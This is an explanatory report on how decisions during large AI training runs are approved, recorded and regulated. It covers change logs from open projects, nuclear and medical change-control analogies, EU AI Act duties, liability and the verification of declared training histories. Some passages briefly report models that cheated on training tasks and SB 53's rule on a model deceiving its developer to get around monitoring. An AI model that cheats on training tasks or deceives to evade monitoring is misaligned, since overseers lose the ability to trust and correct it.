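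Test scores are harder to forecast than the loss because they don't change in proportion to it. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem only if it gets ten tokens in a row right. Raising its accuracy on each token from 90% to 95% lowers the loss on those tokens by only about 0.05, but raises its chance of solving the problem from 35% to 60%. A very small model can score near chance even as the probabilities it assigns to the correct tokens improve.

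Marin therefore forecasts Delphi's test scores by first predicting a smooth measure, such as the probability the model gives the correct choice, and then converting it into a score with an S-shaped curve. The curve comes from other developers' models, so the conversion assumes the same relationship holds for Marin's models. This method extends the forecasts from loss to a few known tests, but it can't predict behaviour that no test measures.

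OpenAI ran into the same limit with GPT-4. The GPT-4 report included a task on which the company's earlier models had done worse as they got larger. The task was to judge whether a past bet was sensible, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 reversed the trend and did well.

More recent figures from OpenAI show the gap more clearly. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers share their pre-training loss as a common measure of progress, and published the company's own values. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi reads these values as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and could do far more. He concludes that nearly all the progress between them came after pre-training. The comparison is rough, because a change of tokenizer may have shifted the values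 and OpenAI admits that it had little held-out text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, commented on the chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Snowball shows how much remains undecided once the loss is known. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that after pre-training it beat Marin 32B on the tests Marin had used to launch that model, with about a tenth of the computation. The team then had to build its post-training methods and data, and he rates the result as equal to GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models. The loss forecast covered none of that work. A loss forecast also wouldn't cover the habits that Anthropic and OpenAI found in their models, such as notes to an imagined reviewer or a fondness for goblins. Those came largely from rewards in later training, so a pre-training forecast correct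 to three decimal places would have been just as accurate without them.

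## Who approves a change and what is recorded

Even with a plan or a forecast, someone has to make decisions during the run. In open projects, outsiders can often find out what changed and why, but rarely who had the authority to approve it. Closed developers disclose even less. Operators of nuclear plants and makers of medical devices and drugs work under change control, rules that set who may alter a process under way, what evidence they need and what they must record.

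### The logs of open projects

Meta's on-call engineers wrote the 114-page logbook of the OPT-175B run. Meta cited publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, an industry and non-profit body, among its reasons for releasing the logbook. The course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote some of the entries. Many record quick repairs, such as a reminder to swap out machine 68, or a note that a machine was down and the job would restart as run 12.52a. Others explain why the engineers changed a setting or stopped a run. Without such notes, a plot would show that the learning rate fell at a certain step but not what concern led an engineer to lower it.

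The team had no formal process for experiments and settled most decisions by debate, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), which gives unofficial notes of a workshop talk by Susan Zhang, who worked on the project. Five engineers had three months and about 1,000 GPUs, and they made about ten false starts in the first month. In a group of five, debate is a real check, because a proposal has to withstand objections from people who know the run. But unless somebody writes the objections down, an outsider can't tell whether the team considered a risk and accepted it or never thought of it.

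Marin holds much of this debate in public. The team opens an issue, a discussion page on the code-sharing site GitHub, for each experiment and links it to the run's code and charts. For the 32B model's problems, it opened separate issues on the first remedies (#1368), the switch to Muon (#1380), the rebuilt optimizer state (#1390) and QK-Norm (#1395). Outsiders can comment before the team acts, as several did about the loss spikes. Marin's list of experiment reports also includes negative results, so that engineers don't repeat those experiments. For example, trials that added text from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange during a cooldown are each listed with the conclusion "No major improvement compared to control".

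Even this record has gaps. The retrospective gives the issue number for the Mantis stage as #1581 in two places and #1681 in a third. It also attributes almost every decision to "we", so a reader learns the reasons for a change but not who had to approve it.

The K2 Team divided authority more clearly between its automatic monitor and the engineer who stepped in when the monitor got stuck. The released logs show the step at which each branch resumed, but they can't show why the engineer went back to step 196,000 instead of another checkpoint unless the engineer also left a note.

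Software updates need a different kind of check, because most of them are supposed to leave training unchanged. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) describes one such check. The laboratory uses its own version of torchtitan, an open-source training library, and brought in the library's latest changes 46 times in seven weeks. Before it accepts an update, it reruns 50 training steps under fixed conditions. The loss, gradient norm and peak memory use must all match the earlier values exactly.

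The gate needs no approver, since an update either matches or fails. It also catches updates that people wrongly assume are neutral. OPT-175B's move to a newer version of Megatron reduced how fast the network's signals grew, so it would almost certainly have failed the gate, and someone would have had to decide whether to accept the difference. But 50 steps are too few to reveal a rare fault, such as the numerical error that Marin found in its output layer.

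### What closed developers disclose

Public accounts of approval inside closed developers mostly concern dangerous abilities and misconduct. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's rule for pausing an activity after a severe alarm and Anthropic's recertification of repaired environments also concern dangerous abilities or misconduct.

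These rules cover whether a model may be released or an activity may continue. No closed developer appears to have published a rule on who may lower a learning rate, replace a data mixture or roll back a pre-training run. Such rules may well exist, since large companies usually restrict who can edit production software. Anthropic accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which shows that a company with many reviewers can still miss a faulty configuration.

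### How the 801 project kept its record

The team behind 801-30B-A3B, a model from SII and Xinxu AI, built its record for AI agents to search as well as for people to read. The record, which *No Second Run* calls the context infrastructure, holds the loss of each layer, the gradient norm of each component, the balance among the experts, every change to the settings and the data mixture, the differences between code versions, and the scores of each checkpoint. Over three months, the project had more than 130 versions of its infrastructure code, and its configuration had 106 fields.

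Four teams (data, infrastructure, training and evaluation) each held part of the evidence, and the hardest faults did not fall within any one team's area. The record also includes failed ideas and why they failed. The 801 team says people in a long run typically waste effort investigating questions that somebody settled weeks earlier.

One fault involved the penalty that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. In the first pilot, which stopped at 1 trillion tokens, the penalty was so strong that the load became almost uniform, which can keep experts from specialising. In the second pilot, which stopped at 3 trillion, layers 15 and 18 became badly unbalanced while the average over all layers still looked normal. Agents compared the timing of these patterns with the code versions and settings, and narrowed the cause to a change in how the software computed the penalty. That change interacted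 with the optimizer state of certain weights.

The table separates what the team changed before the main run from what changed during it.

| Period | Changes |
|---|---|
| Pilots | balancing penalty cut from 0.01 to 0.0001; learning rate cut from 0.0027 to 0.0005; Muon replaced by AdamW for the weights that assign tokens to experts |
| Added for the main run | penalty computed over the whole batch; no weight decay on normalisation and bias weights; new question-and-answer data and revised data shares |
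| Main run, at 7 trillion tokens | web text cut from 48% to 23% of the mixture, with more papers, books and question-and-answer text; new position settings |
| Main run, at 8 trillion tokens | new data sources with the same overall shares; new position settings |
| Main run, last 0.3 trillion tokens | longer sequences, in two steps; both penalties on the weights that assign tokens switched off |

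Everything in the first two rows belongs to the finished model's recipe, because the main run started from scratch. The changes in the last three rows altered a model already in training. The paper presents them as stages of the recipe but doesn't say whether the team had decided their content and timing when the run started.

The faults that *No Second Run* traces in detail, including the three in the data, all appeared in the pilots, although the paper describes its debugging process as repairing a run while it continues. It also lists five other diagnoses from the pilots and the main run, without dating them. In the main run, the imbalance in layer 15 rose sharply between about 2.2 and 6 trillion tokens, and the benchmark gains faded over the same period. The team reports the coincidence but no repair. The published evidence is therefore much stronger for agents improving a recipe between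 runs than for agents repairing a run in progress.

The team's most useful decision during the main run may have been to continue it unchanged. Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the average benchmark score stayed near 61, which could have led engineers to stop the run or change the recipe. The team also gave selected checkpoints a small, fixed amount of fine-tuning and tested them again. The scores after fine-tuning rose from 65.34 to 66.83, so the model was probably still learning things that the tests without fine-tuning missed. The 1.5-point gain is modest, though, and the team did not repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds.

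People chose which problems to investigate first and approved or rejected each fix the agents proposed. Rejected fixes went back for revision. To find a fix, the agents looked for odd outputs, searched all 1,053 subsets of the corpus for similar text and traced each match through the processing stages. For example, when given only the word "deepseek", a pilot model produced what looked like a secret access key and then repeated a configuration file endlessly. The agents traced this to poorly cleaned files in the code data.

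The paper does not say who approves changes to the infrastructure and training settings. It describes the agents proposing fixes and the team revising the configuration, which suggests that people approved the changes but does not establish it. This is the more important gap, because a bad optimizer setting affects every weight, while a bad data fix affects one source.

A record of a change needs the reasons for it as well as the results. During the second pilot, the team compared the old method of computing the penalty with a new one that computes it over the whole batch. After 0.6 trillion tokens, the old method scored 48.52 and the new one 48.28. The team chose the new method because the internal measurements were steadier. That is a defensible judgement, especially as each method had only one run, but someone who saw only the scores would think the team had chosen the worse method.

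### What nuclear plants must ask before a change

In the United States, a federal rule called 10 CFR 50.59 determines when the operator of a nuclear plant may make a change without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reference point is the plant's safety analysis report, which describes the plant and works through the accidents it must withstand. The operator needs a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications, the operating limits in the licence. It also needs one if any of eight conditions applies, which fall into four pairs:

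- The change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident that the report analyses, or the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions.
- It would more than minimally increase the consequences of such an accident or malfunction.
- It would create the possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result.
- It would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, or depart from the method of evaluation that the report uses.

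If none applies, the operator may make the change on its own authority. It must write down why none applies, keep that evaluation, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

The useful feature for a training run is that approval depends on whether a change undermines the analysis behind the last approval, not on the size of the change. An engineer could replace a whole rack of machines without asking anyone, while a small edit to a reward might need review because it could teach the model a habit that earlier safety tests didn't cover. The final condition applies almost directly. If a team changes the test by which it judges the run, a second person should review the change, because a mistake there affects every later decision. Marin's faulty running average of the weights shows how easily such a mistake goes unnoticed.

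The comparison fails because developers have no document that lists the ways a training run can go wrong, with an estimated frequency and consequence for each. Without that baseline, the engineer on duty decides what counts as "more than minimal."

### How makers of devices and drugs approve changes in advance

The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices file a predetermined change control plan, which the agency reviews together with the device. Its December 2024 guidance asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for making them, and an assessment of the benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users. A maker that later changes the device according to the plan needs no new submission, but a change outside the plan may require one.

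A training team could write a plan in advance for its most likely repairs. Marin's team could have written one for the switch to QK-Norm, stating which trial to run first and what result would count as success. Defining success before the trial is the valuable part, because it stops a team from deciding afterward what would have been good enough.

A device maker, however, can retrain the software, test the new version on data from patients with known diagnoses, and discard it if it fails, all while the old version stays in use. A training team can test a change only on the next stretch of the run, and the loss over a few thousand steps is a poor guide to how the finished model will behave. The team also has no equivalent of a device's intended use, such as detecting one disease in one kind of scan, to determine what it should test. The device maker's plan is binding because the FDA has agreed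 to it, whereas a training team whose plan is filed only internally can waive it.

Drug makers' situation is closer to that of the 801 project, with its 106 fields, because a manufacturing process has many settings and only some affect the product. ICH Q12, a guideline that drug regulators and the industry agreed on in 2019, covers changes made after a drug is approved. Under Q12, the maker identifies the established conditions, which are the legally binding elements that assure the product's quality. A high-risk change to one of them needs prior approval, while a moderate or low-risk change needs only a notification. The company manages and documents all other changes within its own quality system. A maker that understands its process better can justify fewer established conditions. Q12 also allows the maker and regulator to agree beforehand on a protocol that specifies the studies a particular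 change requires and the results they must show, which can lower the change's reporting category.

A training team would benefit from deciding before launch which settings need approval to change. It might require two people to agree on any change to the architecture, the data mixture, the peak learning rate or the rewards, but let an engineer change the interval between checkpoints alone and record it in the log. Software could enforce these rules by comparing the configuration at every restart with the last approved version. That comparison would have shown Marin's engineers that their cap on update sizes was off.

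A drug maker learns which settings matter by producing many batches and testing each against a specification, whereas a large training run is like a single batch. A setting's importance can also change during the run, as it did with Trinity Large's penalty on output logits, so any sorting of settings by importance would have to treat changing a setting late in the run as riskier than launching with the same value.

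### Safety cases before a run continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. British regulators of nuclear power and offshore oil have long required safety cases from operators, who bear the burden of proof.

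Unlike change control, such a requirement would have the reviewer of a safety case decide whether the whole run should continue, even if nobody had changed anything. That would address faults that build up unnoticed under an unchanged recipe, such as the cheating that OpenAI later found its training had reinforced. Change control could then keep the safety case valid between reviews. If the case relied on the isolation of the training environments, for example, a change that weakened the isolation would send the case back for review, much as the nuclear rule requires certain changes to go back to the NRC.

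The case for continuing a run is hard to support with evidence because it has to cover abilities and habits that the model doesn't have yet, and developers can't forecast these the way they forecast the loss. A cautious developer could instead argue that the model is contained well enough to do little harm during training, whatever it learns. After the break-in at Hugging Face, an outside reviewer would have good reason to test that claim. The value of the rule would also depend on who judges the case. OpenAI decided by itself when its paused runs were safe to resume in August, and a rule that left that decision to the developer would mainly change what gets documented.

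### A change record for Marin 32B

Marin's switch to QK-Norm is a good test of a change record, because the team published enough to fill in most of the fields afterwards. The trial limits under "expected effect" are invented, because Marin's accounts don't include any.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Around step 80,000, after 2.68 trillion tokens, the loss rose and did not return to its earlier level. |
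| Evidence | For: the spikes came back within a few thousand steps of a restart with rebuilt optimizer state; the loss eventually climbed under Muon; the OLMo team, Google DeepMind and others reported that QK-Norm gives large models more protection against spikes. Against: the 8B model and a 70B trial were stable without it; Muon was not properly tuned; the update cap had been off by mistake before the failure. |
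| Alternatives | Tune Muon further; keep the network and look for better settings; start again with QK-Norm and lose 2.68 trillion tokens. |
| Approver | The team. The retrospective names no individual. |
| Expected effect | A temporary rise in the loss, then no more lasting spikes. Stop the trial if the loss has not recovered within 500 steps, or if it spikes and fails to recover within 3,000. |
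| Rollback point | The checkpoint at step 80,000, with the old network. |
| Result | The loss recovered after about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes did not return over the next 80,000 steps. |

The record would have made little difference to the decision, because the evidence for the switch was strong and the trial needed few resources. But it does show that the rollback point was weak, since returning to step 80,000 with the old network would have restored a run that the team could not keep stable. The real fallback was to start training again from scratch, and an approver should know that before agreeing to the trial.

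The expected effect is the field that a team can't honestly fill in afterward. Marin wrote its retrospective after the run, when it knew that the switch had worked. Its earlier report on the repair was written closer to the event, but also after the result looked good. In that report, the team admits that pride had kept it from using QK-Norm sooner. If an engineer writes down the expected loss and the stopping rule before the trial, the team can't quietly reclassify a disappointing result as acceptable.

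### Idle machines and spikes at night

One objection to requiring approval is that expensive machines may sit idle during the wait. The OPT logbook, as quoted in the course notes, reads "Letting nodes idle costs $2500/hour so it is strongly discouraged". If that refers to the whole cluster of about 1,000 GPUs, waiting eight hours for a colleague to wake up would have cost $20,000. At the same rate per GPU, the same wait would cost $2 million on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

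Interruptions are also frequent. Waiting eight hours for approval at each manual restart that Zhang and colleagues counted would have added up to at least 11 days. The run had little time to spare for this, since *OPT-175B*, a reference page on the model, estimates that the machines were already training only 52% to 59% of the time. Small teams may also have no second person available, as with the lone researcher in Google's account of Marin 32B.

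A team can answer much of this objection by approving routine responses in advance. It then needs no new approval to replace a broken machine and resume from the latest checkpoint, or to roll back under a rule like the K2 monitor's. The team approves the rule once, and the software can apply it at any hour. A team could also let the engineer on duty go back a limited number of tokens or halve the learning rate, as long as the engineer writes a note afterward.

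In an emergency that no rule anticipates, review can come after the change. Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency when it must act at once to protect the public and can see no adequate action within the rules. A licensed senior operator must approve the step beforehand, so a named, qualified person is still responsible for it. The plant must notify the NRC as soon as practical, and within an hour at the latest.

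A training run is easier to interrupt than a reactor, because engineers can stop it at a checkpoint without harming the model. During a review, the machines can continue training on a trial branch, which the team discards if the reviewer rejects the change. The Marin 32B team did roughly this when it ran several short trials from step 80,000 before settling on QK-Norm. It could have asked a colleague for a written opinion during those trials without losing any machine time.

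When a team reviews a change only after making it, reversing the change means discarding all the training done since. That is one night of training if the review happens the next morning, but after two weeks the reviewer will be under pressure to find the change acceptable. A team that allows emergency changes therefore needs a deadline for the review, and has to keep the checkpoint from before the change until the review is over.

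## What the law requires developers to document about a run

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States do not require developers to log changes to a training run as they happen, the way nuclear operators must log changes to a plant. The European Union requires developers to describe how they trained a model, but mostly to regulators and only on request. American state laws focus on severe risks and incidents. New EU rules on product liability may give developers a stronger incentive to keep good records, because missing records can count against a company in court.

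### The EU's documentation rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Annex XI lists the technical documentation a provider must keep, including the design of the training process, the key design choices with the reasons and assumptions behind them, the data, and the computation used.

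Annex XI has no entry for changes made after a run starts, so a provider has to record such a change only if it falls under one of the other headings. Adding QK-Norm to Marin 32B would surely count as a key design choice. The K2 engineers' decision to go back to step 196,000 probably would not. A new data mixture would be partly covered, because the provider has to describe the data it used but not explain when or why the shares changed.

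The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out what signatories must document. The European Commission's accompanying *Model Documentation Form* recommends 400 words on the training process and 200 words on how and why the developer made its key choices. By comparison, the logbook of OPT-175B ran to 114 pages. In 200 words, a provider could truthfully write that it revised the data mixture once and repaired instabilities as they arose.

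The AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body) and national authorities can request both descriptions and must keep them confidential. Businesses that build products on the model do not receive them. The public gets a summary of which content was used for training, so a source that engineers added halfway through could look the same in it as one used from the start.

Signatories must update the documentation when the facts change and keep old versions for ten years after release. They must also protect the documents from unintended alteration (Oliver and Bommasani). These rules apply only to versions of the form, so a signatory could follow them and still delete the logs of its discarded branches.

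### When the duties begin

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. A rollback, a change of architecture or a new round of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't create a new model with a new set of duties.

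The duty to document applies to models that a provider places on the market, and under the code the paperwork must be complete by then. The documentation therefore doesn't have to keep pace with the run, and a developer can reconstruct its reasons after training, when it already knows which changes worked. The Act's definition also leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. It is unclear how this exclusion fits with a lifecycle that begins months before release, and the guidelines don't bind the courts.

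Providers must report one kind of change to the Commission during training, an increase in computation that takes the model past a legal threshold. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must track its computation during the run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. A team that planned to use 9 × 10²⁴ operations and then extended the run by a fifth would reach 1.08 × 10²⁵ and would have to report it. The provider must state the amount of computation and how it made the estimate, but not why it extended the run.

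Mid-run changes also complicate the count of training compute. Under the guidelines, a provider must include the compute used to train any existing weights it starts from, so a warm start does not reset the total. Developers need not count failed experiments that only taught their staff something. The Commission does count the compute used to generate discarded synthetic data, because a developer has to generate many samples to pick the best. By that logic, a developer that trains two branches and keeps the better one might have to count both, even though the erased branch resembles a failed experiment in that none of its updates survive in the model. The difference will seldom matter, because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. Marin's discarded Bison stage, for example, would add 17% to the 6.44 trillion tokens used to train the finished model.

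Most of the runs with detailed public records fall outside the stricter rules anyway. A standard estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For the K2 flagship, with 24 billion active parameters and about 17 trillion tokens, this gives 2.4 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the threshold. Open models below the threshold are also exempt from the documentation duty if their developers publish the weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence and do not charge for them. The teams that have published the most about their runs may therefore be exempt from this duty.

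### Severe risks and incidents

For models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) goes further by requiring signatories to run quick evaluations throughout the lifecycle. Signatories define the trigger points for these evaluations themselves, using measures such as elapsed time, training computation or stage of development. A change to the training recipe isn't among the examples, but a developer could add it.

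Signatories may continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Before release, they must send the AI Office a report that justifies this judgement and describes how they decided to proceed. They must also record the key decisions they make when assessing and reducing these risks, and show them to the AI Office on request. OpenAI's pauses in August 2026 would clearly belong in such a record, but a cut in the learning rate to control a loss spike would not. Anthropic's decision to discard three days of reinforcement learning might belong there if the company saw the unwanted habits as a sign of a severe risk.

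The report must include a changelog, which records revisions to the report rather than to the model. A developer that deliberately changes a model already on the market must update the report before releasing the changed version. No similar requirement applies to changes made before the first release.

The chapter also gives a reason to keep records that applies well to training runs. Signatories accept that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they learn of a serious incident, so they must track it in advance. They must provide a root cause analysis after an incident, and the first report on a serious cybersecurity breach is due within five days. Because OpenAI still had the evidence, it could later establish that cheating had become more common during one of its training runs. A company that had overwritten its transcripts and checkpoints could describe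 only what the finished model did.

### How far the EU rules are in force

The Commission could not enforce these duties in their first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Amendments in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, but providers of general-purpose models already have to comply, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

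The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office expected providers to have drafted their documentation by then, and it asked extra questions of those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler's firm represents such providers. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had and how they changed their practices in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The answers could reveal mid-run changes that the documentation form would have missed.

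Companies that don't sign the code can comply in other ways, but the European Commission warns that they may receive more requests, including for details of modifications over a model's whole lifecycle. Non-signatories may therefore have to disclose more about their runs than signatories.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a report that summarises those assessments. The report does not have to describe the training process.

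The state would learn of a mid-run change mainly through an incident report. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and has 15 days to notify the state's emergency services office. SB 53 also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but not about training in general, so it would probably not cover an error like Anthropic's first account of which puzzles it had used to train Claude Opus 4.5.

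New York's RAISE Act is similar and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits. An auditor could learn much more about a run than someone reading a published summary, but only with access to the logs and a standard to compare them with.

| Rule | Would a mid-run change appear? | Who would see it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | if it is a key design choice or alters the data or computation reported | AI Office and national authorities, on request | in force; fines possible since August 2026 |
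| EU code, safety chapter | if it is part of managing a systemic risk | AI Office | voluntary |
| California SB 53 | mostly through a risk assessment or an incident | the public, in summary; the state, for incidents | in force |
| New York RAISE Act | mostly through an incident | the state | takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | if the audit covers it | the auditor | annual audits from 2028 |
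| White House accord | if the company's controls or auditor cover it | the company's board and auditor | voluntary |

The US president and six technology companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

### What a missing record could cost in court

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. They have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Businesses can't claim under the directive, so if an AI agent deletes a company's database, the company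 would have to rely on its contract or other law.

The training record comes in through the rules on evidence, which work in three steps:

1. The injured person presents enough facts to make the claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise.

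If a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself and his family sues, the court might order the company to disclose its safety tests and any record of training changes that affected how the model responds to people in distress. Withholding such a record would put the company at a serious disadvantage.

The rule is weaker if the company never kept a record, because it can only disclose evidence it has. On its own, this would reward companies for keeping few records, but a second presumption reduces that incentive. A court can presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The company then needs evidence to rebut the presumption, which could include a training record. A company might also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available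 at the time. This would be hard to argue if its monitoring had flagged the problem during the run, or if it could not show what its monitoring had found.

Breaking the AI Act's documentation rules would not automatically make a model defective under the EU's Product Liability Directive. The directive presumes a defect when a product violates a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and a company could argue that a duty to keep documentation is not such a requirement. A court also cannot simply adopt the definition of a model's lifecycle in the European Commission's guidelines, because the Commission states that they do not apply to liability law. Courts have not yet decided how these rules apply to language models.

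### Who answers for a fault

The provider's duties under the AI Act and the manufacturer's duties under the directive fall on the company that puts its name on the product, not on an engineer who changes the learning rate during a run. If another company builds a product on the model, both companies may be liable, the first as maker of a component and the second as maker of the product. Under most legal systems, employers are also liable for mistakes that staff make in the course of their work, though the engineer may still be fired.

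The code of practice also makes senior people in the company responsible. Samwald and colleagues suggest that one executive, such as the head of research, should manage the risks from models, while another who does not run research or product development supports and monitors that work. A committee of the board oversees both. This makes sense for training runs, because the people on call rarely decide how much time a run gets, how many staff monitor it or whether there is a rule for the emergency they face.

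Even with a complete log, it may be impossible to identify the decision that caused a fault. The usual legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened anyway. For a training decision, that requires a second model trained without it, and almost nobody trains one. With k changes, each of which the team could have made or left out, there are

2ᵏ

possible recipes. Arcee's team made six changes at once before the successful run of Trinity Large, so separating all their effects, including the ways they interact, could take 64 runs. Undoing one change at a time would take only six extra runs, but it fails when two changes would each have caused the fault alone. Removing either one leaves the fault in place, so each change looks harmless.

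The problem also arises on a smaller scale. Anthropic attributed Claude Opus 4's early willingness to follow harmful instructions only partly to the missing dataset, so a court that had to pick one decision as the cause would have had little evidence for its choice.

Product liability avoids most of this difficulty. The claimant has to link the defect to the harm, but not to a particular choice during training. The company is no less responsible if the defect resulted from hundreds of its small decisions. The internal cause matters more when a claimant alleges negligence, when the developer wants to recover money from a supplier of faulty data, or when the AI Office wants to know whether the fault could recur in the next model.

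### Checking a declared training history

Regulators mostly have to trust what developers tell them about a run. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament point out that the most demanding EU duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results. Researchers have also proposed ways to verify the training history.

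Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips regularly store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on, which is a short code computed from the weights that changes if anyone alters them. Developers would keep enough records to show how they arrived at those weights, and regulators would track the chips so that nobody could train on hidden ones.

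Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, worked out how to check such records. The developer hands over a transcript with its data, settings, code and checkpoints. The check has three parts:

- The developer commits to a random seed in advance, so that it can't search afterwards for starting weights that make a false history look plausible.
- The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps up to the next one, and compares the result W′ with the declared weights W. The segment passes if the distance ‖W′ − W‖ is below a set tolerance.
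- The verifier measures the loss on the text the developer claims to have used. Models briefly memorise what they have just read, so the loss on that text should be lower than on similar text the model has not seen.

The memorisation test can reveal that a developer never used some of the text it declared. It is much less useful for finding text that the developer did not mention, since the verifier would have to guess what to test. Repeating a segment can reveal undeclared text, but only if the verifier picks the right segment. If a verifier repeats a randomly chosen share q of the run, and m segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is about

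1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The K2 software saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps, which divides the flagship's pre-training into 1,800 segments. If engineers had secretly used another data source for 5,000 steps, or 20 segments, a verifier who repeated 1% of the run would have about an 18% chance of catching them. Repeating 5% would raise the chance to 64% but would mean training on another 0.76 trillion tokens. The verifier could improve the odds by choosing segments in which the weights changed unusually fast.

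### What rollbacks and new mixtures do to the check

The verifier can still check a run after a declared change of data, because the transcript lists the new batches and the verifier uses the same ones. For an architecture change such as QK-Norm, the verifier must also convert the old weights into the new network exactly as the developer did. If the verifier repeats a segment that contains an undeclared change, the result should not match the developer's.

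The advance commitment is harder to preserve, because a developer can fix the order of its data at launch only if it already has all the data. The K2 Team and Marin's 8B team did not have it all, so they would have had to make a new commitment each time they switched data. Between commitments, a dishonest developer would have some freedom to choose a convenient seed.

Rollbacks create another gap, because every segment of the accepted trajectory can pass the check while the transcript omits the discarded branches. A developer that repeats a stretch ten times and keeps the branch with the best scores has shaped the model by that choice, even though every step in the transcript is genuine. Shavit's chips would help because they would also store fingerprints from discarded branches. The developer would have to explain any fingerprint that didn't fit the declared history, so it would need to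 keep records of those branches too.

Chance differences between runs limit how strict the comparison can be. As the K2 flagship's replays showed, the same checkpoint can lead to a loss spike in one attempt and not in another. A verifier might therefore see a spike that is missing from the developer's transcript, even though the transcript is accurate. A wider tolerance would avoid false accusations but make small changes easier to hide.

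Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, tackled this by making training repeatable. The developer computes in higher precision than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded the close cases. An auditor with a different type of GPU can then follow that record and get identical weights. They demonstrated the method on a language model with 117 million parameters. The K2 flagship is about 3,200 times larger and was trained on many processors at once, so it is unclear whether the method would be affordable at that size.

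Storage is also an obstacle. If a checkpoint holds three 4-byte numbers for each of the flagship's 375 billion parameters (the weight and the optimizer's two averages), it takes up 4.5 terabytes. Keeping all 1,800 would take about 8 petabytes, not counting any erased branches. A developer could keep fewer checkpoints, but then each segment between them would be longer and take more computation to repeat. The EU code requires signatories to keep their documentation for ten years, but not the checkpoints that an outsider would need to test it.
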